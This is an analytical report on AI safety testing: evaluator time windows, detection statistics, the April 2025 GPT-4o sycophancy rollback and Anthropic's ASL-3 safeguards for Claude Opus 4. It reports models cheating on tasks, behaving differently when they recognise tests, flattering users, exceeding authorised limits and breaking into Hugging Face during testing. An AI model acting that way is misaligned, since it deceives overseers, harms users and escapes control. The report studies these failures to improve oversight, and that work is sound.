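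The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had run some of its most demanding misuse tests only on older models. In these tests, the developer trains a model further on specialised data, for instance in biology, to find out how dangerous somebody else could make it. OpenAI did create a "helpful-only" version of o3, which answers harmful requests instead of refusing them. Testing that version helps show what o3 already knows, but is less useful for finding out what it could learn from specialised data.

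The difference mattered because o3 was close to a higher risk rating. OpenAI wrote that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that its test results were a lower bound on what o3 could do. More effort to draw out the model's abilities might therefore have changed the rating. In June, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was increasing its safety testing because it expected its next generation of models to pose a greater biological risk.

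### What automation can replace

OpenAI is right that programs can do much of the testing, even when the questions aren't multiple-choice. For example, an earlier OpenAI model graded long written answers in o3's test on planning a biological attack.

However, the tests took a lot of human work to prepare. OpenAI designed the questions and marking scheme with specialists from the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, and a biosecurity expert checked the automated grades. For a test on laboratory procedures, 19 scientists with doctorates answered the questions so that OpenAI could compare the model with them. Reusing this work saves the company time, but only until models score too highly for the tests to tell them apart. OpenAI noted that the test on biological attacks was already nearing this point, known as saturation.

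Programs can also reduce how much people have to read. METR wrote a classifier to find signs of cheating in o3's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries and sent back the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 random others. METR's staff could then check the classifier by reading fewer than 1% of the queries, without OpenAI having to share the rest. They confirmed that the flagged cases involved cheating.

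But METR still needed people to decide what counted as cheating, because its automated methods raised many false alarms. The methods also missed some cheating. METR compared two of them on an earlier Claude model, and together they found five real examples. An AI monitor caught four, and a search for suspiciously high scores caught three. METR had made little effort to refine the monitor, so a better one might miss fewer.

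Dangers are harder to find when nobody has written a test for them. Testers of GPT-4 needed two months to discover some of its abilities. A benchmark could then check later models for those abilities, but it would not have helped to discover them. Both sides of the argument over o3 may therefore be right, since OpenAI may have been checking for known dangers faster than before while giving people less time to look for new ones.

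Developers also need time to act on what they find. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), describes a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again. A developer that has time for only one round must either release its fix untested or delay the launch, unless it has an earlier version to fall back on, as OpenAI had with GPT-4o.

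### How much a short window can miss

Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 of every 200 runs. If each run is independent, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − 1/200)ⁿ.

| Runs | Chance of seeing the behaviour at least once |
|---|---|
| 50 | 22% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 600 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

A tester who can make 40 runs a day would complete 200 in five days and 600 in fifteen, which would raise the chance of seeing the behaviour from 63% to 95%. If four groups had to share those 40 daily runs equally, each would make only 50 in five days and have a 22% chance of seeing it.

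A clean result after a short test is also weak evidence. If a tester finds nothing in 100 runs, they can rule out with 95% confidence only behaviours that occur more often than about once in 34 runs. A behaviour that occurs once in 200 runs would still occur about 5,000 times if customers ran the model a million times.

These rates are realistic. METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of software tasks, so 100 runs would have had about a 50% chance of including an example. But on one task from another set, o3 eventually cheated every time. The choice of tasks can therefore matter as much as the number of runs. Suppose a behaviour appears on only one task out of 200, but appears every time the model attempts that task. A tester who has time to set up only 100 of the tasks has a 50% chance of seeing the behaviour, even after running each task ten times, for a total of 1,000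 runs.

For the most serious risks, a developer needs to find much rarer failures. In June 2025, Heidecke said of biological misuse that even "one in 100,000 performance" would not be sufficient (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A tester would need about 300,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that rare. Skilled red-teamers look where failures are likely, so a few days of their work may reveal more than thousands of automated runs.

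All these figures depend on the model behaving the same way in a test as it does in use. In a system card passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic concluded that the model could often tell the two apart, even when it didn't mention this. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, extra runs of the same test won't help, and somebody has to design a more convincing one.

### Outside testers in 2025 and 2026

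Testing times since 2024 do not show a steady decline. The table lists some of the times that miclchen collected with the help of an AI model and then spot-checked. They include only times that somebody disclosed, so they may not be typical.

| Model | Launch | Tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
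| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
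| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR had more time to test OpenAI's models in 2025 than it had for o1-preview. After testing o1-preview, METR reported that it could not confidently put an upper limit on the model's abilities. By contrast, the time that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had to test Anthropic's models fell from 8 days for Claude Opus 4.5 to 3 working days for the next Opus, about ten weeks later. Most of these testing periods were far shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most such tests.

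Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people or pursue hidden aims, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch. It expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop, so it declined to give any formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model without one from Apollo. Declining was more useful than giving a weak all-clear, since readers at least knew that the assessment was missing.

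By July 2026, some testers were getting days instead of weeks to test models, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reached its usage limits. Larger benchmarks also needed more and more computing power.

Harder tests can be expensive to build. The evaluation company EquiStamp was asked to make a more difficult version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. A benchmark with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million. One AI company dismissed the problem and told Canal that its model could look for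 new flaws on the open internet. That would be cheaper, but it would move the test from a controlled setting to other people's systems.

More access doesn't guarantee a clear answer, either. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final version, a version without the usual safeguards, and access to the model's unedited reasoning. METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For o3 this had been about an hour and a half. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its estimate ranged from 11 hours, with cheating counted as failure, to more than 270 hours, with cheating counted as success. METR considered none of its figures robust.

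METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but some of the evidence came from the company whose model METR was testing. Another week with the same tasks would probably not have helped much, because METR needed tasks on which the model couldn't cheat.

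### Depending on the developer

Outside testers can work on an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers therefore "have to stay on their good side", and he blamed this dependence for the short windows and limited access. A tester who wants to examine the next model has a reason to hold back criticism of the testing conditions for the current one. This is a version of the audience problem described earlier, but here the developer also chooses its audience by deciding which testers get access.

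Contracts add to the developer's power. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company requires outside testers to sign non-disclosure agreements. It also reviews and approves what they publish, which it describes as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers all its testers payment, which never depends on the result. METR refuses payment for this work but accepts access and free use of models from developers, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

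METR said it did not change any conclusions in its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation because of OpenAI's review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Developers can also ask outsiders to review their methods instead of having them repeat the tests. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. For the tests, OpenAI trained the model to be as dangerous as it could, which took computing power and expertise that few outside groups have. It then gave its methods and results to outside experts, whose review took several weeks and led OpenAI to change its procedure. Such a review costs much less than repeating the tests, but reviewers can miss problems they would have found by using the model themselves.

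### Testing during training

Even a longer testing period just before release would come too late for some dangers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that somebody could steal an unreleased model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could cause harm on its own while the company uses it internally. METR therefore wants companies to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and to test for dangerous ones before many employees start using it. METR still considers testing before release necessary.

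This argument became more persuasive in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote afterwards, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." Chan agreed that earlier tests would help, but said they would not solve the problem of containing a system much smarter than the people testing it.

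Earlier testing would also ease the deadline problem. Testers would have time to learn how to use a new model, and the developer could fix a fault before training the model further. METR warns that if the developer penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. METR suggests instead fixing the flaw in the task that made cheating possible, which is easier while training is still under way.

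The two largest developers began trying this in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes how METR had already placed a red-teamer inside Anthropic for three weeks, with instructions to imagine being an evil Claude and work out how to run an unauthorised AI system inside the company. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data and the model's architecture remained off limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings on risks.

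OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo and two other groups in November. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the agreements give them access to training checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each group needs. He welcomes the choice of groups but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised in September. Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, but it can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

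Embedding evaluators at a company takes many more people than testing a model before release. Apollo is sending six people for four months to assess a single company. The companies also worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the measures under discussion include having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would worsen the shortage of evaluators.

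Bringing in larger firms would increase the number of evaluators but could weaken their independence. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying it, although the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

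Early test results also go out of date as training continues. Suppose testers make 100 runs on each of ten checkpoints, and a dangerous behaviour appears in 1 of 200 runs. If the behaviour is present throughout training, they have a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. If it first appears in the last checkpoint, only the last 100 runs could reveal it, and the chance is 39%. Developers that test during training therefore still need to thoroughly test the version they intend to release, which delays the launch.

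## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the tests that decided its launch

Extra testing time only helps if some test measures the harm and the people deciding on the launch act on the result. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI had run its usual tests, with mostly good results, and some of its own experts had warned that the model felt wrong, so a shortage of time doesn't seem to have been the main problem.

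Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company recognised that this could endanger users' mental health.

### How the update reached users

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by having them write answers, rating the answers with several reward signals, and making highly rated answers more likely. For the April update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

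Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). They report that engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, which give some users a new version and compare their behaviour with that of other users. One version, called HH internally, did best. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

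| Check before launch | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness, on fixed sets of questions | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus answers about topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
| Expert spot checks | How the model felt to experienced designers | Some said it felt slightly off |
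| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users liked it |
| Sycophancy evaluation | None in the launch process | No result |

The two accounts differ on what the experts said. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. But if the employees are right, OpenAI had identified the problem before the launch, and a better test was needed mainly to persuade the decision-makers.

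Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, although OpenAI has not said who made the final decision. OpenAI says it considered whether to withhold the update on the experts' subjective impressions alone, and decided to launch because users had responded well. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

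OpenAI would have lost little by waiting, compared with holding back a new flagship model. The update was routine, the latest of several to GPT-4o, and users already had a working version. A delay would have postponed some improvements and whatever growth HH would have brought.

### Why good figures outweighed the warning

OpenAI could compare the A/B results for HH with those of other versions and with its goals for ChatGPT. A judgement that a model is "slightly off" can't be quantified, so anyone who wants to stop a launch because of it has to defend their taste against data from real users. The data also supported what the company wanted for commercial reasons. In early 2023 OpenAI had hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT, which Turley recalled as controversial at the time. By April 2025 the share of users who came back each day or week had become an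 important measure.

OpenAI's spokesperson defended this measure by saying that people return to a product they find useful. That is reasonable, but people may also return for flattery or out of dependence. When OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused these outcomes, since unhappy people may use ChatGPT more. But it does mean that a rise in use is not clear evidence that an update is good for people.

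The A/B test was also poor evidence because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings and then judged it by similar ratings. A model that learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both training and testing. Choosing the winner from several versions makes this worse, and the effect grows with the number of versions compared. Suppose that return rates depend equally on a version's usefulness and flattery, and that the two traits vary independently along bell curves. The winner among five versions will then be about 0.8 standard deviations more flattering than the average version, and the winner among twenty will be about 1.3 more.

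A vague warning can be more informative than a precise figure. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 updates have a serious fault of this kind, and users like 90% of updates whether they have the fault or not. A good A/B result then leaves the chance of a fault unchanged at 10%. Suppose also that experts say a model feels off for 60% of faulty updates and 20% of sound ones, regardless of what users think. Among the 900 updates that users like, the experts would object to 54 faulty ones and 162 sound ones, so an objection raises the chance of a fault to 54 in 216, or 25%.

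When the experts in this example object, they are wrong three times out of four. Even so, a company should wait if releasing a faulty update would do more than three times the damage of delaying a sound one. OpenAI could have used a delay to find out what the experts were reacting to.

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so no test result on it could inform the decision. The evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested for some kinds of misbehaviour by the model, such as deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop launches. Its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process either. OpenAI discouraged sycophancy in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, but had no step in the launch process to check whether a new version complied.

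OpenAI could have tested the update for sycophancy with the technology of the time. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and OpenAI was already working on its own but had given priority to other tests. That choice fits Simon's account of satisficing.

### What OpenAI changed

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release. It also promised to block releases on qualitative evidence even when A/B results looked good. This second promise was the most important change, because a sycophancy test would catch a repeat of the April mistake but not a harm nobody had written a test for. OpenAI also planned to have volunteers test some models before launch. Volunteers might notice faults that ordinary users miss, but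 people who sign up to criticise a chatbot may be less susceptible to its flattery than the people most at risk.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less sycophantic in early tests. A system card passage quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive* gives GPT-5's main chat model a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, where lower is better. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The traffic measurements are more persuasive than the offline score, because a model may do well on a fixed set of messages and badly on what people actually write. *GPT-5s Are Alive* also warns that training against obvious flattery may produce flattery that people don't notice.

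Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with Common Sense Media, also judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. In October 2025 OpenAI updated the model again with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes new evaluation sets for that launch, including one on emotional reliance, so at least some of the research that had been outside the launch process in April was now part of it.

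OpenAI was still under commercial pressure. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and that same month Turley told all staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. This pressure gave staff a reason to want good results from the new tests, though it doesn't mean OpenAI relaxed them.

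It is harder to tell whether the changes held in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports offline evaluations except where noted, and HH had done well on the same broad type of test. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn after the model failed safety tests. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. This suggests that a model's misbehaviour can now block a launch. But because Astra had failed tests, the case is little evidence of whether OpenAI would keep its harder promise to stop a launch when the figures look good but experienced people are uneasy.

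### Whether other safety benchmarks have the same weakness

OpenAI's mistake would matter less if developers could use well-made outside tests. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks, most of them in industry. Those in industry didn't use published benchmarks to evaluate deployed systems. They relied on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback, which they could keep adapting. One participant thought companies often publicised safety benchmarks for public relations, and another worried that the scores created a false sense of safety.

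Four of the five participants had never updated their benchmarks after publication and had no plans to. Updating took time and money, and they often didn't know whether anybody was using their work. Yet they knew that benchmarks go out of date. Once the questions are public, they may end up in developers' training data. For this reason, the fifth participant gave each of his datasets an estimated expiry date.

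The interviews also help explain why developers are slow to adopt tests that can block a launch over harms like sycophancy. Such tests require someone to decide which answers are harmful, and people disagree. One participant, who worked on mental health, held repeated training sessions and several rounds of marking because even clinicians struggled to agree on what counted as harm. A launch team can dispute a score based on such judgements more easily than a count of how many people came back the next day.

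Li and colleagues' five interviews can't establish how the industry works. They found participants mainly through professional contacts and social media, and the benchmarks covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity, where right answers may be less clear than in tests for dangerous biology or hacking. The study's main recommendation, to connect benchmarks to feedback from real use, is sensible, but OpenAI had plenty of feedback on the April 2025 update, and it was mostly about what users liked. Feedback about harm has to come from other sources, such as clinicians who review conversations.

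Some benchmarks have a different flaw. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capability, so a developer can present ordinary technical progress as progress in safety. If the correlation is 0.9, differences in general capability account for 81% of the variation in safety scores (0.9² = 0.81). Such a benchmark would add little when a developer has already narrowed its candidates to the most capable ones. It could also miss sycophancy, because OpenAI had tried to make the April update better at science and coding, and the update flattered people more.

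### The case for releasing, observing and repairing

OpenAI generally uses iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, watching how people use it and fixing what goes wrong. After the April update, it argued in its defence that its evaluations "won't catch everything" and that real use reveals subtle or new problems. Testers can't easily prepare for uses that don't exist yet. For example, far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier.

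Real use also produces far more conversations than testing can. Finding a failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations takes about 300,000 random test runs, as the calculation for o3 showed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each of them had only one conversation a week, they would produce 300,000 conversations in about six minutes. A company can also limit the harm from an update by releasing it in stages. If an update harms 1 user in 10,000, releasing it to only 1% of ChatGPT's users would harm 500 people instead of 50,000.

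HH seems to support this approach, but only for developers that can withdraw a model after release. Users found in a weekend a problem that months of preparation had missed. OpenAI reversed the release in about a day and added a test that it should have had already. It could reverse the release because the model ran on its own computers. A developer that lets people download its model's weights can't take them back.

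But this only works for harms that somebody notices. Users complained loudly about absurd praise, but a person whom the chatbot has convinced of a delusion has no reason to complain. In March, before HH, OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. The company was then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of psychological distress. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the version it restored in April was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept that version because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

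OpenAI did not release a less validating default model until August. Noticing and fixing the obvious flattery therefore took days, while the less visible problem took about five months. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Reporters can't tell how many of these crises would have happened without the chatbot, and few can have involved HH, which was available for only a few days. The cases still show how serious the unobserved harm might have been.

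An A/B test would also have struggled to detect it. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause. In a trial with 10,000 users, that would be about seven people. Even if an update doubled that number, the average rating would hardly change.

### Robinson's objection

In October 2026 David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and argued in The Atlantic that iterative deployment had become too dangerous. He had spent three and a half years at the company, where he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

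Robinson mainly argued that releasing systems and fixing problems afterwards "guarantees periodic failures", a phrase quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. A company can tolerate such failures while they are small and reversible, but they become more serious as models become more capable. He also argued that current tests can't guarantee how a model will behave after release, and that "something much closer to perfection the first time" is needed instead, a phrase that Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* reproduces from Bloomberg.

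If each launch has an independent 5% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one in 12 launches is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Reducing that to 1% would require a chance per launch of about 1 in 1,200. No company launches often enough to confirm such a low rate from experience. A company could reach it with two safeguards that each fail slightly less than 3% of the time, but only if they fail independently. Two checks that both reward user approval, as OpenAI's training signal and A/B test did in April 2025, would often fail together.

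Robinson wants AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of protection and slow planning, so that one person's error can't cause a disaster. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports proposals that companies rely more on safety experts from other fields and that, before much more capable systems are built, researchers find out how to make models choose safely when nobody is watching.

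The comparison has limits. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* points out that nuclear power and aviation also learned many of their rules by trial and error, through disasters. AI companies could borrow their methods for handling human error, but no other industry can teach them how to predict what a new model will do. And NASA's many layers of review didn't prevent the drift that led to *Challenger*.

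Robinson's recent examples, the attack on Hugging Face and a model that got around its internet restrictions, both happened while OpenAI was testing or training models, so they are not strictly failures of iterative deployment. They support his wider complaint about a culture that expects to solve problems as they come up. They also weaken the defence of iterative deployment, because a staged public release can't limit the harm from a model that escapes before its release.

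OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. These measures would address some of Robinson's concerns, and holding back a model is the opposite of releasing it to see what happens. But OpenAI still judges what it can safely manage, and Robinson complained that the people who make that judgement are too confident.

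## Claude Opus 4 and safeguards applied without proof that they were needed

In May 2025, a month after the GPT-4o update, Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time. The company feared that the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use biological weapons. Unlike OpenAI, which had no launch test for sycophancy, Anthropic had tests for the harm it feared, but the results were inconclusive. Its safety framework required stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for models that reached that capability threshold. Anthropic launched Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having determined whether the model needed it.

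Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes this as erring on the side of caution, and the company reserved the right to remove the protections if further tests showed the model didn't need them. But the choice was less voluntary than this suggests, because Anthropic's framework applied the stricter standard both to models that had reached the threshold and to models not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it. Once the test results were unclear, the company could either delay the launch to keep testing or launch with the protections.

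Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company wasn't certain the model posed a severe risk. It applied the safeguards because it hadn't ruled out that the model could help "a novice terrorist, someone like Timothy McVeigh", who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, to make a far more destructive weapon.

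### What the tests found

The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial described in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while another group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

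According to *Claude 4*, a set of online study notes on the model, the control group scored 25% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, each give or take 13 percentage points. Opus 4 multiplied the score by 2.53, just under Anthropic's limit of 2.8 for acceptable risk. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, multiplied it by 1.70.

The trial was too small to show which side of the limit Opus 4 was on. To reach 2.8, the group with Opus 4 would have needed a score of 70%, which is well within the margin of error. If both scores were off by 13 points in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50/38) or as high as 6.3 (76/12). The ratio also can't exceed 4 when the control group scores 25%, because even perfect plans score only 100%. The commentary *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* makes this point and includes a reply, evidently from Anthropic, that the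 company measures uplift in several ways and knows this metric is "a bit weird in the way it caps out".

The other evidence was mixed. Some outside red-teamers found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tested before, and it did better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, at tasks related to acquiring a virus. But The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes passages from the system card that also mention critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding in practice. Opus 4 was no better than Sonnet 3.7 on short computational biology tasks.

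Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, asked how Anthropic had reached its decision from such tests. The question is fair because writing a plan is much easier than building a working weapon. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues later found no significant overall benefit for novices, so the protections may have been unnecessary in May 2025. But Anthropic didn't have those results, and it only had to decide whether it could rule out the danger.

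### What the protections comprised

Anthropic could launch on time because it had started preparing safeguards early. When it released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, it judged its older safeguards sufficient for that model but expected a later one to come close to the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company then decided to apply stronger safeguards to its next most advanced model whether or not tests showed they were needed. It wanted the safeguards ready in advance and expected to need practice to get them right.

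The main safeguards against misuse are classifiers, which at first blocked only help with biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, which reliably get past a model's protections across many questions. The experts it consulted thought AI would mostly help with weapons through long processes and repeated exchanges, so the company was less worried about the model leaking a single fact that anyone could look up. A later section covers the classifiers' design and cost.

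Anthropic supplemented the classifiers with slower monitoring and a bug bounty for universal jailbreaks. It also worked with firms that watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and planned to patch its classifiers within days or weeks of finding one. Before launching Opus 4, it ran the bug bounty on Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the new classifiers, so it could test the safeguards without waiting for Opus 4.

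The ASL-3 security standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attackers who try to steal the model's weights. The company introduced more than 100 new controls. The most unusual one limits how fast data can leave the computing systems that hold the weights, which works because the weights are very large. If they took up a terabyte, a thief copying 100 megabytes a second would need less than three hours. At 1 megabyte a second, the theft would take almost twelve days, and the security team would have that long to notice. Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and had not yet made them this strict.

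These measures required staff as well as computing power. Anthropic had expected the standard to require 5–10% of its employees to work on security, and reported that 5.2% worked in security or "security-adjacent" roles. That barely meets the commitment, as we would expect from a company looking for the cheapest adequate option.

### A late change to the security standard

On 14 May, eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the list of people its security had to stop, a change it called a minor revision to a footnote. The ASL-3 standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from this list. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insiders working for a state.

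The footnote's definition of "sophisticated" makes the revision more significant. The term covers anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, so an employee doesn't need any special skill to qualify. Critics objected that Anthropic had not said how many employees this included, and that a company shouldn't quietly lower a requirement just before it has to meet it.

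Some of the new controls still make theft harder for these employees. For example, anyone who wants access to the weights has to give a reason and get a second person's approval. Stopping a trusted insider is very difficult, and it may be better for a company to promise less than to break an ambitious promise. Still, the change loosened the rule just as it was about to apply. In Barkett and colleagues' terms, this looks more like drift than learning, although the timing alone can't prove that Anthropic would have failed the earlier standard. Being cautious about whether a standard applies achieves less if the company can also weaken the standard.

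### When to protect without waiting for the test

Adding a safeguard can be cheaper than finding out whether a model needs it. Let S be the cost of the safeguard, E the cost of the evaluation and the delay it causes, and q the probability that the evaluation would show the safeguard is needed. A developer that tests first pays E, and also pays S with probability q, so its expected cost is E + qS. A developer that adds the safeguard without testing pays S, which is less than E + qS when q is greater than 1 − E/S.

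| Safeguard (S) | Test and delay (E) | Chance it is needed (q) | Test first (E + qS) | Protect now (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.3 | 4.2 | 4 |
| 40 | 2 | 0.6 | 26 | 40 |
| 40 | 2 | 0.3 | 14 | 40 |

If safeguards cost S = 4 and the test costs E = 2, the developer should skip the test when it thinks the chance q that the model needs safeguards is above 50%. Anthropic noted that determining whether a model has crossed a threshold takes longer as the model approaches it. This raises E, and at E = 3 the developer should apply safeguards immediately even if q is only 0.3.

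Anthropic also expected to need the safeguards for later models. This favoured protection, because launching them early only brought much of the cost forward. If half of the safeguard cost S would have been due within months anyway, the extra cost of protecting now falls from 4 to 2. Testing first can then never be cheaper, because the evaluation alone costs E = 2.

Tests can also miss a danger. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of needing the safeguard, the test misses one in five models that need it, and releasing such a model unprotected does damage worth 20. Testing first then costs 2 for the test, an expected 0.24 × 4 = 0.96 for the safeguard and an expected 0.06 × 20 = 1.2 in damage, or 4.16 in total. Protecting immediately costs only 4, though testing first would cost 3.2 if the test were perfect. The damage in this example is five times the cost of the safeguard, but for biological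 weapons the possible damage is a much larger multiple of the cost of a classifier.

OpenAI made the same kind of choice twice. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks by itself, as High risk for biology and chemistry. In February 2026 it gave its first High rating for cybersecurity to its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. In both system cards OpenAI said it was acting as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

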